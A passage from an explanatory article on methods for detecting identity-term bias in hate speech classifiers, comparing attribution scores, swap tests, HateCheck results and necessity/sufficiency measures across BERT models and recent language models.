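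BERT's accuracy on these texts averaged 77.8% over ten training runs, so it wrongly flagged 22.2% of them, or about 2,800. Its average precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that it flags) on the Gab test set imply that it flagged roughly 9% of the non-hateful posts there. It was more than twice as likely to flag a newspaper passage naming a group as it was to flag a non-hateful post from Gab, a site known for hate speech.

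The identity terms seem to explain most of the gap between BERT's false positive rates on newspaper texts and Gab posts. When the researchers deleted all 25 terms from the training and test texts and retrained BERT, its false positive rate on the newspaper texts fell to 10.2%, while the rate on Gab stayed at roughly 9%. Other differences, such as the frequent accounts of war and crime in news reports, might also confuse a classifier trained on social media, but they seem to explain less of the gap.

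However, recall on Gab fell from 66.8% to 60.1%, so the classifier missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful test posts. Kennedy and colleagues also removed random subsets of the terms from the linear classifier's input, from none to all 25, and found the same trade-off between false positives and detection. Because the terms helped the classifiers recognise hate speech as well as causing errors, Kennedy and colleagues argue that a classifier should interpret identity terms in context instead of ignoring them. They then developed a training penalty based on SOC scores.

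Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment on the original data, starting from the original code. They got worse results overall but the same pattern. The table's last column gives F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Classifier trained on Gab | *New York Times* texts wrongly flagged | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Kennedy and colleagues | 24.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% |
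| Linear, terms removed | 10.3% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| BERT, Kennedy and colleagues | 22.2% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| BERT, terms removed | 10.2% | 60.1% | 63.4% |
| BERT, Purohit and colleagues | 29.5% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| BERT, terms removed, Purohit and colleagues | 15.7% | 56.0% | 57.8% |

Removing the terms cut BERT's false positives on newspaper text by about half in both studies. The effect on detection is less certain. Recall varied widely between training runs, and Purohit and colleagues found a loss of less than 2 percentage points.

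The BERT classifier trained on Gab is a strong case for the view, because the conclusion that it was oversensitive to identity terms is well supported. People already knew that skewed data can teach a classifier to treat a group's name as a sign of hate speech. SOC then showed that several such names had large effects in the trained classifier. The classifier also made the expected mistakes on a separate set of texts, and removing the names eliminated many of them.

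### How much of the evidence comes from the scores

The newspaper test uses only the classifier's labels and the assumption that the texts are harmless, so it would support the same conclusion without any SOC scores. To show that SOC scores reveal bias, a researcher would need to show that terms with higher scores cause more false positives. Kennedy and colleagues could have made this comparison with their roughly 500 texts per term, but they report a single accuracy figure for all 25 terms together. "Black" and "gay", two of the words they use to introduce the problem, aren't in the top 20, and the published results don't show whether the classifier handled them any better than "muslim".

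The choice of terms also limits what the test can show. Kennedy and colleagues took them from the words that best predicted hate in the linear model, so that model's reliance on them is unsurprising. The BERT ranking avoids this problem because it covers other words too. But the newspaper test uses only the 25 selected terms, which were the most likely to cause false positives. The list has "homosexual" but not "heterosexual", and "muslim" but not "christian". The test can therefore show that the classifier overreacts to the selected terms, but not that it treats Muslims worse than Christians.

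A second set of classifiers shows that a word's weight in a linear model is a poor guide to BERT's errors. Kennedy and colleagues trained these classifiers on sentences from Stormfront and tested them on 5,000 *New York Times* texts containing ten of the identity terms, all of them among the linear model's top features for the Stormfront data. The linear model flagged 33% of the texts. BERT flagged only 8%, and removing the terms made almost no difference. Although the ten words predicted hate in the training data for both classifiers, BERT apparently learned to handle them without many false positives on newspaper text. Kennedy and colleagues published no SOC ranking for this BERT classifier, so it is unknown whether the terms also scored high there. If they did, a large score is not enough to infer that a classifier often flags harmless text.

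Some words in the Gab ranking are hard to explain as prejudice. "Nihon", a Japanese name for Japan, came 8th, "niro", presumably from Robert De Niro's surname, came 14th, and "nitrous" came 17th. The likely cause is BERT's tokenizer, which splits even some identity terms into pieces, as *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes. All three words start with "ni", as does the slur at the top of the ranking. If the tokenizer splits the slur after those two letters, the classifier could learn that "ni" signals hate and react to it in unrelated words. Kennedy and colleagues don't discuss these entries, so this explanation is an inference.

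The language model could make the effect larger. In INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), the code for Jin and colleagues' paper, the language model used with BERT also works with word pieces. After the piece "ni", it might generate text like that surrounding the slur in the training posts. Words like "nitrous" are also probably rare on Gab, so their averages may come from only one or two posts.

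The high score for "niro" may still point to a real fault, because a classifier that reacts to this word could flag harmless posts about the actor. But the score doesn't show that the classifier is biased against him, and the score for "nihon" doesn't show that it is biased against Japanese people. An identity term that shares a piece with a slur could get a high score in the same way, whatever the training posts said about the group.

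A large average score also doesn't show that a classifier ignores context. Kennedy and colleagues write that their models neglect the words around an identity term, but BERT correctly classified nearly 78% of the 12,500 newspaper texts as not hateful, even though every one contained such a term. The term alone was usually not enough for the label "hate". *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) tests for over-sensitivity by measuring how often the label "hate" remains when the identity term is kept and the rest of the text changes, which is a narrower property than a large score.

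### Scores on known mistakes and comparisons between groups

Attribution is more convincing when researchers apply it to texts whose correct labels show that the classifier made a mistake, because the score then helps to locate the cause. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) does this with commercial moderation services. In sentences that the services wrongly flagged as hate speech, words such as "gay", "jews", "hindu" and "disabled" were among those that contributed most to the decision. If a sentence was otherwise neutral and only the group's name pushed it towards "hate", the researchers counted this as a specific kind of bias.

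A large score on a correctly classified text can even mislead readers about which group is worse off. Mosca and colleagues invented a tweet that called Muslims "the worst, together with their god". Their classifier, a small network trained on tweets labeled for racism and sexism, gave it a 75% probability of being racist, and "muslims" had a large Shapley value. They also wrote a similar tweet about black people and their slang. The classifier gave that tweet only a 24% probability of being racist, and no word had much effect.

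Both tweets are racist, but the classifier missed the one about black people, so in this pair the group with the small attribution score got less protection. Someone who saw only the scores might instead suspect bias against Muslims. Mosca and colleagues inferred bias because the prediction changed with the target of the hate, and they used the Shapley values to see how the model reacted to each target. Their two tweets also differ in other words, such as "god" and "slang", which makes the comparison imprecise. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* changes only the identity term and finds that this reverses the verdicts of four current large language models on 0.9% to 10.5% of hateful templates.

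## The view that bias should be tested by swapping identity terms

Some researchers define bias as a difference in treatment, so they test for it by replacing one group's name with another's and comparing the classifier's outputs, without measuring word importance. *Lost in Moderation* gives two reasons for including such a test in an audit of commercial moderation services. Comparing error rates between groups requires correct labels and assumes that the texts about each group are equally hard to classify. A swap avoids both problems because the two texts are identical apart from the group's name.

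### Perturbation sensitivity analysis

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) generalized the test in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. They swapped the names of famous people instead of groups. Their toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69, although both sentences express the same feeling.

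To find out how common such differences are, they took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, including Reddit. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. If f(x) is the score of the original comment x, and f(x_n) is its score with name n in place of the pronoun, their measures are:

score sensitivity of name n = average over comments of [f(x_n) − f(x)]

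score deviation = average over comments of the standard deviation of f(x_n) across names

score range = average over comments of [highest f(x_n) − lowest f(x_n)]

Score sensitivity compares each name with a pronoun, which makes it similar to occlusion. A classifier that added 0.03 to the score for every name would have a sensitivity of 0.03 for each of them, but a deviation and range of zero, because those two measures compare the names with one another.

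For toxicity, the score deviation was 0.022 to 0.025 and the range was 0.10 to 0.12, depending on the source. Some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Even shifts this small changed many labels. Among comments that the classifier flagged with the pronoun, the name, or both, it flagged 10% to 40% in only one version, depending on the threshold. Names also tended to affect the score more in comments with low toxicity scores, which contained less other evidence of toxicity.

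### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, swapped identity terms. Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a probability of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a probability of 0.02. They say that a classifier has counterfactual token fairness if, for every text x and every version x′ with a different identity term from a fixed list:

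|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference that the tester will accept. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the differences for each text:

gap for x = average over all x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Garg's gap differs slightly from the individual unfairness measure that Wang and colleagues use, which averages the swapped probabilities before subtracting. If a text scores 0.7 and its two swapped versions score 0.5 and 0.9, the swapped versions average 0.7, so the individual unfairness is zero, while Garg's gap is 0.2. Averaging first can therefore hide unequal treatment when some swapped versions score higher than the original and others lower.

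Garg and colleagues trained their classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on short comments from another forum, where the average gap on nontoxic comments was 0.140. One method they tried for reducing the gap, which they call blindness, replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder, so the network gets the same input whichever group is named. Another, counterfactual logit pairing, penalizes the network during training when a text and its swapped version get different raw scores. Blindness reduced the gap to exactly zero, and the strongest version of logit pairing reduced it to 0.002.

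| Sentence | Original classifier | Blindness | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The blind network passes the swap test perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags all four harmless sentences, while the original flags only one. Four sentences is a small sample, and Garg and colleagues found that methods with smaller gaps were better at recognising nontoxic text in real comments that contained identity terms. Still, the example shows that a classifier can treat all groups equally but badly.

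### How a swap differs from occlusion

Hiding "Muslims" measures whether the word matters to the classifier. Swapping it for "Christians" measures whether it matters which group the text names. If hiding either word leaves the same text, the two tests are related by simple arithmetic:

s(Muslims) − s(Christians) = [s(Muslims) − s(blank)] − [s(Christians) − s(blank)]

The swap difference is the occlusion score of "Muslims" minus the occlusion score of "Christians", so equal scores cancel out, however large they are. The swap difference can also be large when one term's score is small. If "Muslims" scores 0.5 and "Christians" scores −1.5, the swap difference is 2, and someone who occluded only "Muslims" would miss most of it.

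Suppose the toy classifier Model B, which adds 5 for an identity term in any context, does so for every group's name. It then flags both "Muslims live here" and "Christians live here", so it passes the swap test, but occlusion reveals the reliance on identity terms that causes these false positives. A supporter of the swap test could reply that this classifier is inaccurate but not unfair. However, its errors would mainly affect people who write about group identity, which members of minority groups may do more often than others.

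### HateCheck

Testing for such errors requires harmless and hateful sentences with known labels. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a set of these in *HateCheck*, with identity terms that can be swapped. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and listed 59 abilities that a hate speech classifier might need. They kept the 29 for which they could write clearly labelled sentences. Eighteen of the resulting tests contain hateful text, and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it.

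Most of the sentences come from templates, an approach that Dixon and colleagues had also used. The researchers filled each gap with terms for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and every other sentence from its template. This left 3,728 sentences.

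Tests F18 and F19 cover neutral and positive mentions of groups, and tests F22 to F24 cover abuse of targets that the researchers' definition of hate speech doesn't protect. The correct label for all five is "not hate". Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on two BERT classifiers, trained on different sets of tweets, and on two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows how often each system was correct.

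| Test | Example | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F18: neutral mention | "I live with two [group]" | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| F19: positive mention | "I love [group]" | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100% |
| F22: abuse of objects | "I really can't stand cauliflower" | 87.7% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 100% |
| F23: abuse of individuals | "You make me sick" | 27.7% | 55.4% | 84.6% | 100% |
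| F24: abuse of other groups | "Artists are parasites to our society" | 35.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 98.4% |

Identity terms were only one cause of the first BERT classifier's false positives. It flagged 79% of neutral mentions, which fits the view that it is too sensitive to group names, but it also flagged 72% of the abuse aimed at individuals, which contains no group name to hide or swap.

Perspective's accuracy on the swapped templates was almost the same for every group, between 79.6% and 80.8%, yet it flagged 46% of positive mentions. This pattern is close to the blind network's, but Perspective was a service that websites used. Averaging over many templates could hide some differences between groups, however. SiftNinja made no mistakes on F18 and F19, but it detected only 9% of hateful sentences. A classifier that labeled everything "not hate" would pass every swap test, so a classifier's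 swap results can only be interpreted alongside its error rates.

The swaps did reveal unequal treatment in the BERT classifiers. The classifier trained on 25,000 tweets was correct on 34.9% of the templates that named women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The second classifier was correct on 37.1% of the templates that named disabled people.

### Swaps that change the meaning

A common objection is that the correct label sometimes depends on the group, in which case a swap test counts correct behaviour as bias. Changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes a familiar insult, and changing "black power" to "white power" can turn a harmless comment into a toxic one. Prabhakaran and colleagues make the same point about names. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same sentiment score.

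Training a classifier to pass the test can make it worse at detecting abuse. When Garg and colleagues trained their network with the strongest version of logit pairing, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original network had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that swapping the group could change the correct label in 27 of the 83 comments and in none of the 20. Swaps that change the meaning therefore seem to explain about a third of the 83 misses.

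Researchers limit this problem in several ways. Garg and colleagues focused on nontoxic comments, because a toxic comment is more likely to depend on a stereotype about one group. *Lost in Moderation* uses 34 pairs of terms chosen to be neutral. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis* averages over varied comments, which works if swaps that change the meaning are rare or their effects cancel out. Changing one word can also leave a text that makes no sense, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) proposes changing several sensitive words together.

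These methods measure differences in treatment, but people still have to judge which differences are fair. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked language models to write jokes in which a member of one group mocks another, and then reversed the roles. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 43.8 percentage points higher for a white person mocking a Black person than for the reverse. Kim and colleagues treat this gap as unfairness, although they note that many people find jokes about less powerful groups less acceptable. Someone who shares that view could say that the two requests are not equivalent.

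### Artificial sentences and lists of terms

HateCheck's sentences average fewer than nine words and are much tidier than most posts. Real comments can be used instead, but swapping terms in long ones often produces nonsense, so Garg and colleagues used only comments of up to ten tokens. Their original classifier's average gap was 0.140 on nontoxic comments and 0.180 on nontoxic template sentences. Here the templates gave a fair idea of the problem's size in short comments but overstated it somewhat. There is no such check for longer posts. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness.

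The tester also has to list the identity terms in advance, and can miss bias on terms left off the list. To see how much this matters, Garg and colleagues kept 12 terms out of training. The blind network had no gap on the training terms, but its gap on the 12 held-out terms was 0.090, almost the same as the original network's 0.091. Logit pairing reduced the gap on the held-out terms slightly, to 0.076 at best.

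Adding terms to a template is easy, and *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) gives this as one reason for using HateCheck. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages, including Tagalog and Thai. But someone still has to think of each term. Occlusion can help because it can score every word in a text. For example, "mosques" came near the top of Kennedy and colleagues' ranking, although it wasn't on their list of identity terms. A tester could build swaps around such words.

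### Language models as moderators in 2026

Recent language models do much better on HateCheck than the BERT classifiers did. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that four current models from Chinese developers have balanced accuracies of 95% to 97% (the average of a model's accuracies on hateful and harmless text). It then measures each group's excess error, which is how often a model is wrong about that group minus how often it is wrong about the other six groups in the same templates.

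Two of the models still missed more hate against women, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 Preview labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic lowered the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

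Differences in false positives mostly disappeared when only the group's name varied. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but in identical templates the excess was only 3.6 points. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes these for only some groups, so a simple comparison of error rates would have exaggerated the effect of the group's name.

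The models' shared mistakes were mostly unrelated to identity terms. All four misclassified 26 sentences, 24 of which abused individuals or other unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama-3, which wrongly flagged 8% of neutral mentions of groups but 62% of abuse aimed at individuals. Hostility seems more likely to make these models flag a sentence than a group's name alone.

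Other models and tests give much worse results. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open models, most of them small and from 2024 or earlier, on 100 harmless and 100 toxic statements about groups. Both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless statement that described coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. The last column of the table gives false positives on a separate set of harmless messages from online conversations.

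| Model | Harmless statements about groups flagged | Toxic statements about groups missed | Other harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% | 2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything, so its 94% is weak evidence about how far it relies on identity terms. Gemma-2-9B is more likely to be oversensitive to group names, since it flagged harmless statements about groups almost five times as often as the other messages. But the two sets of messages differ in other ways, and only a swap or an occlusion test could isolate the effect of the names.

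The prompt also affects error rates. Hu asked the models to answer A for "flag" and B for "do not flag". Swapping the letters reduced Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on another set of harmless prompts from 97% to 33%. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, flagged 10% of harmless items across Hu's seven test sets and missed 19% of harmful ones.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for classifiers. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. They measured agreement with the majority judgment by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although its developers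 designed it mainly for requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

Explaining reclamation in the prompt brought GPT-4o closer to the community's judgments but made Llama 3 worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved mainly by becoming more lenient. The average probability it assigned to a post breaking the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

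Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, with kappa near or below zero for almost every system. A swap can't confirm that the low agreement reflects unequal treatment, because most groups have no equivalent reclaimed word to substitute. Chance and Chang had to compare different posts for each slur, and those posts may also differ in how hard they are to judge.

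## The view that a good hate speech classifier should need the identity term

A swap test replaces one group with another, but a tester can also replace the group with something that isn't a group. "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not, so a good classifier should change its label when "oranges" replaces "women". Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues use this pair in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) to argue that an identity term should affect how a classifier labels a hateful sentence.

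This view is based on the definition of hate speech, which Röttger and colleagues give as abuse that targets a protected group, or targets people because they belong to one. The target is therefore part of what makes a text hate speech, and the identity term is usually the word that names the target. If hiding "women" in "I hate women" makes the hate score fall sharply, the classifier is taking the target into account, as the definition requires.

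This conflicts with the idea of fairness behind much attribution research. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, found that researchers most often use attribution to check whether a model relies on words associated with protected groups. The implied ideal is a "colourblind" model that ignores such words. A hate speech classifier that ignored them could not tell "I hate women" from "I hate oranges". The ideal is reasonable for a program that sorts résumés, because a name or pronoun reveals nothing about skill.

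The argument is weaker for toxicity classifiers. Wang and colleagues prompted language models to count insults and threats as toxic whether or not they mention a group. Under that definition, an insult is still toxic without the group's name, so a large drop in the score is harder to justify. Interpreting an attribution score therefore requires knowing whether the classifier is supposed to detect hate speech or toxicity.

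### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır and colleagues distinguish two ways a word can be important to a prediction. A word has high necessity if changing it would change the prediction, and high sufficiency if keeping it would preserve the prediction even if the other words changed. For a perfect classifier, "women" in "I hate women" would have fairly high necessity but low sufficiency, because naming a group is not hateful in itself.

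Let f(c) be the classifier's label for a text c, where c is drawn from texts similar to the original. Let a be the scored word and a′ any other word in its place. For the label "hate", the definitions are:

necessity of a = P( f(c with a′ instead of a) = "not hate" | c contains a and f(c) = "hate" )

sufficiency of a = P( f(c with a instead of a′) = "hate" | c contains a′ and f(c) = "not hate" )

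The vertical bar means "given that". Necessity is the chance that removing the term from a flagged text makes the classifier stop flagging it. Sufficiency is the chance that inserting the term into an unflagged text makes the classifier flag it. Only high sufficiency suggests that the classifier is oversensitive to the term.

Occlusion resembles necessity, except that it measures how far the hate score falls instead of whether the label changes. This is why it could not distinguish the two toy classifiers on "I hate Muslims". Both models stop flagging that sentence when "Muslims" is removed, so the term is equally necessary in both. But only Model B flags the harmless sentence "Muslims live here", so the term is sufficient by itself only in Model B.

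Whether an identity term is necessary depends heavily on what replaces it. If "women" in "I hate women" is replaced with "Muslims", a fair classifier should keep the label "hate", but if it is replaced with "oranges", an accurate classifier should drop the label. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when current language models rated the risk of prompts on a five-point scale. Replacing the factor that a model ranked as most influential with a contrasting one changed the rating 71% of the time on average, compared with 31% when the replacement was a different wording of the same kind of risk.

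### Estimating the two scores

Sampling similar texts separately for every word would take too long, so Balkır and colleagues change several words at once and use each new text to score more than one word:

1. They mask a random subset of the words. The subset includes the scored word when they estimate necessity and excludes it when they estimate sufficiency.
2. A language model fills each gap with one to seven tokens. Adjacent masked words count as one gap.
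3. The classifier labels the new text.
4. They repeat this until each word has about 100 samples for each score, and take weighted averages.

If a text has n words and k of them are masked, the averages are:

necessity ≈ Σ (1/k) × [label changes] / Σ (1/k)

sufficiency ≈ Σ (1/(n − k)) × [label stays "hate"] / Σ (1/(n − k))

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. The researchers also subtract a baseline prediction from the sufficiency average. The weights divide the credit equally, so if three words change together and the label changes, each gets a third. If two original words remain and the label stays "hate", each gets half.

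Even a good classifier gets a sufficiency above zero from this procedure. In "I hate Muslims", the procedure can replace "I", "hate" or both while keeping "Muslims", with weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. If each choice comes up equally often, the language model writes only harmless text and the baseline is zero, then Model B flags all three kinds of new text and has a sufficiency of 1. Model A flags only the text that keeps "hate", so its sufficiency is 0.25, even though it never flags a harmless mention.

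### Why the language model must write harmless text

Filling the gaps with words keeps the test sentences closer to natural text than deletion does, but an ordinary language model might insert abuse next to "Muslims", as in Sampling and Occlusion. A good classifier would flag the new abuse, making "Muslims" appear sufficient when it wasn't the cause. If the language model replaced "hate" with a hostile verb 80% of the time, Model A's sufficiency would rise from 0.25 to 0.85.

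An ordinary language model could also make the necessity score too low, because it might complete "I hate ___" with another group's name, and a correct classifier would still label the sentence "hate".

Balkır and colleagues therefore trained their language model only on 130,430 harmless texts from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. The model's completions for "I hate ___" included "surprises" and "crying".

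### Six classifiers

To test the method, the researchers trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets, named after their creators. Founta and Davidson consist of tweets, and Vidgen consists of Reddit posts. One classifier in each pair learned to detect hate speech, and the other abuse in general. The researchers then scored "women" and "Muslims" in 120 explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences, leaving out any that the classifier did not flag. The last column of the table shows how often each classifier flagged HateCheck's neutral and positive mentions of the same group.

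| Classifier | Term | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | women | 0.54 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 0.011 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | women | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.021 | 2% |
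| Davidson, hate | Muslims | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 31% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.012 | 36% |
| Vidgen, hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.045 | 42% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

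The Founta hate classifier shows most clearly why the distinction between necessity and sufficiency matters. Necessity was similar for the two terms, at 0.82 for "women" and 0.89 for "Muslims", but sufficiency was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". The classifier flagged 2% of harmless mentions of women and 78% of harmless mentions of Muslims. A sufficiency of 0.29 is close to Model A's, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is oversensitive to "women".

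The same contrast appears in a pair of sentences, "These women disgust me so much" and "These Muslims disgust me so much". The identity term's necessity was 0.99 for "women" and 1 for "Muslims", but its sufficiency was 0.3 for "women" and 1 for "Muslims". Changing "disgust" usually stopped the classifier from flagging the sentence about women (necessity 0.96) but rarely the one about Muslims (0.2).

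A classifier can need the identity term and still be unfair. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity scores in the table and flagged at most 2% of abuse aimed at individuals, objects or unprotected groups such as artists. But it also flagged 82% of harmless mentions of Muslims, so a protected group's name was often enough by itself to trigger a flag.

Balkır and colleagues also expected classifiers trained to detect abuse to have lower necessities, because abuse doesn't require a target group. This was true in five of six comparisons; the exception was Davidson's necessity for "women". They expected classifiers with low necessities to flag more abuse of other targets, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessities on average and flagged 72% of abuse aimed at individuals. But three classifiers with the same necessity for "women", 0.82,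 flagged 15%, 28% and 61% of such abuse. Two of these three were trained to detect abuse, so for them flagging an insult to an individual is correct.

### Where a single score fails

The abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson datasets gave "Muslims" almost the same SHAP score (0.39 and 0.37), but the Founta classifier flagged 78% of harmless mentions of Muslims and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. The term had high sufficiency and lower necessity in the Founta classifier, and the reverse in the Davidson classifier. A reader can't separate these two effects in a Shapley value, because it averages what a word adds when few other words are present with what it adds when most of them are.

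LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" a score of −0.002 in the Davidson hate classifier, which flagged 78% of harmless mentions. All the LIME averages were small, and most were smaller in magnitude than their variation between sentences. The researchers used LIME's default settings, so other settings might have given better results.

A high SHAP score still seems to be some evidence of oversensitivity, though weaker evidence than high sufficiency. Across the 12 rows, the correlation with the share of harmless mentions flagged is 0.95 for sufficiency, 0.76 for SHAP, 0.62 for LIME and 0.49 for necessity. These figures are rough because the rows come from only six classifiers.

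The closest the experiment came to plain occlusion was a version in which the researchers left BERT's mask token in the gaps instead of filling them. In that version, "Muslims" had a necessity of 0.36 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.52 in the Davidson one, so the Davidson classifier, which had far fewer false positives, appeared to rely more on the word.

Sufficiency has an advantage in this comparison because it is close to a direct count of false positives. Keeping "Muslims" and surrounding it with harmless text produces harmless sentences about Muslims, and the score is largely the share of them that the classifier flags. HateCheck measures the same thing with handwritten sentences. The high correlation therefore shows that generated sentences can substitute for handwritten ones more than it shows that sufficiency explains how the classifier works. The method is still useful because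 it can start from any flagged post and doesn't require anyone to write templates.

Researchers have since tried to separate the two effects during training. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) distinguishes the "useful impact" of identity terms from their "misleading impact", and reduces the misleading impact by subtracting the words' direct effect from their total effect. In both toy models, "Muslims" has a total effect of 5 on "I hate Muslims". In Model A, the word adds 2 of those points by itself, so subtracting them would leave the 3 that depend on the hostile verb, while in Model B it adds all 5 by itself, so the subtraction would leave nothing.

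### Limits of the evidence

Balkır and colleagues tested two of HateCheck's seven groups and trained each classifier once. The false positive rates come from only 45 harmless sentences per group, so 2% is one sentence and 78% is 35. The hateful sentences are short and explicit, and the identity term is normally their only reference to the group. In a longer post that also mentions mosques or the Quran, the target might still be clear after "Muslims" is replaced. A good classifier should then keep the label "hate", so low necessity would not be a fault.

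The researchers say that the quality of the generated text is mixed and tends to fall as the number of gaps rises. This affects sufficiency most, because its weights favour samples in which few original words remain. Some completions also change more than intended. In one rewrite, a sentence calling a group "the dumbest people" became a denial that this was true of Americans, which changed both the target and the meaning.

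The method also needs far more new texts than occlusion. It required 66,120 for the 120 sentences, or about 550 per sentence. Generating them took about six hours on a quad-core processor, although all six classifiers could use the same texts. Using mask tokens instead is faster and changed the sufficiency scores by no more than 0.01, but it lowered every necessity score.

Bharti et al. show in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* that necessity and sufficiency, even together, may not reveal every feature that matters to a model, and they propose a measure that covers the range between them. Suppose a classifier flags any text with at least two of three warning words. In a text with all three, removing one doesn't change the label, and one alone isn't enough to produce it, so testing one word at a time would give all three words zero on both scores. Masking several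 words at once, as Balkır and colleagues do, largely avoids this problem. If every subset were equally common, each word would get a necessity of 0.57 and a sufficiency of 0.5.

All six classifiers are BERT models, and newer systems may behave differently. The current language models tested in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* make so few mistakes on HateCheck that researchers would need harder sentences to test whether sufficiency predicts errors. The fault still occurs, though. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 that were not hateful, including one that called gay people "awesome". Pawar and colleagues show that the distinction between necessity and sufficiency still matters for current models in general. When they ranked the factors behind decisions by Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the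 correlation between the two rankings was as low as 0.18 for some models.

### Averages over hateful and harmless posts

If a large score is correct in a hateful post and suspicious in a harmless one, an average over both kinds is hard to interpret. For example, if half of the posts are hateful, the identity term has the same average occlusion score in Model A as in the third toy classifier introduced earlier, s = −3 + 2.5H + 3.5M, which also flags "Muslims live here". The score is always 3.5 in the third classifier, but in Model A it is 5 in hateful posts and 2 in harmless ones.

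If the share of hateful posts in the test set rose to 80%, Model A would average 4.4 and the third classifier 3.5. Ranking the two by this average would make Model A look more biased, although only the third classifier flags harmless mentions.

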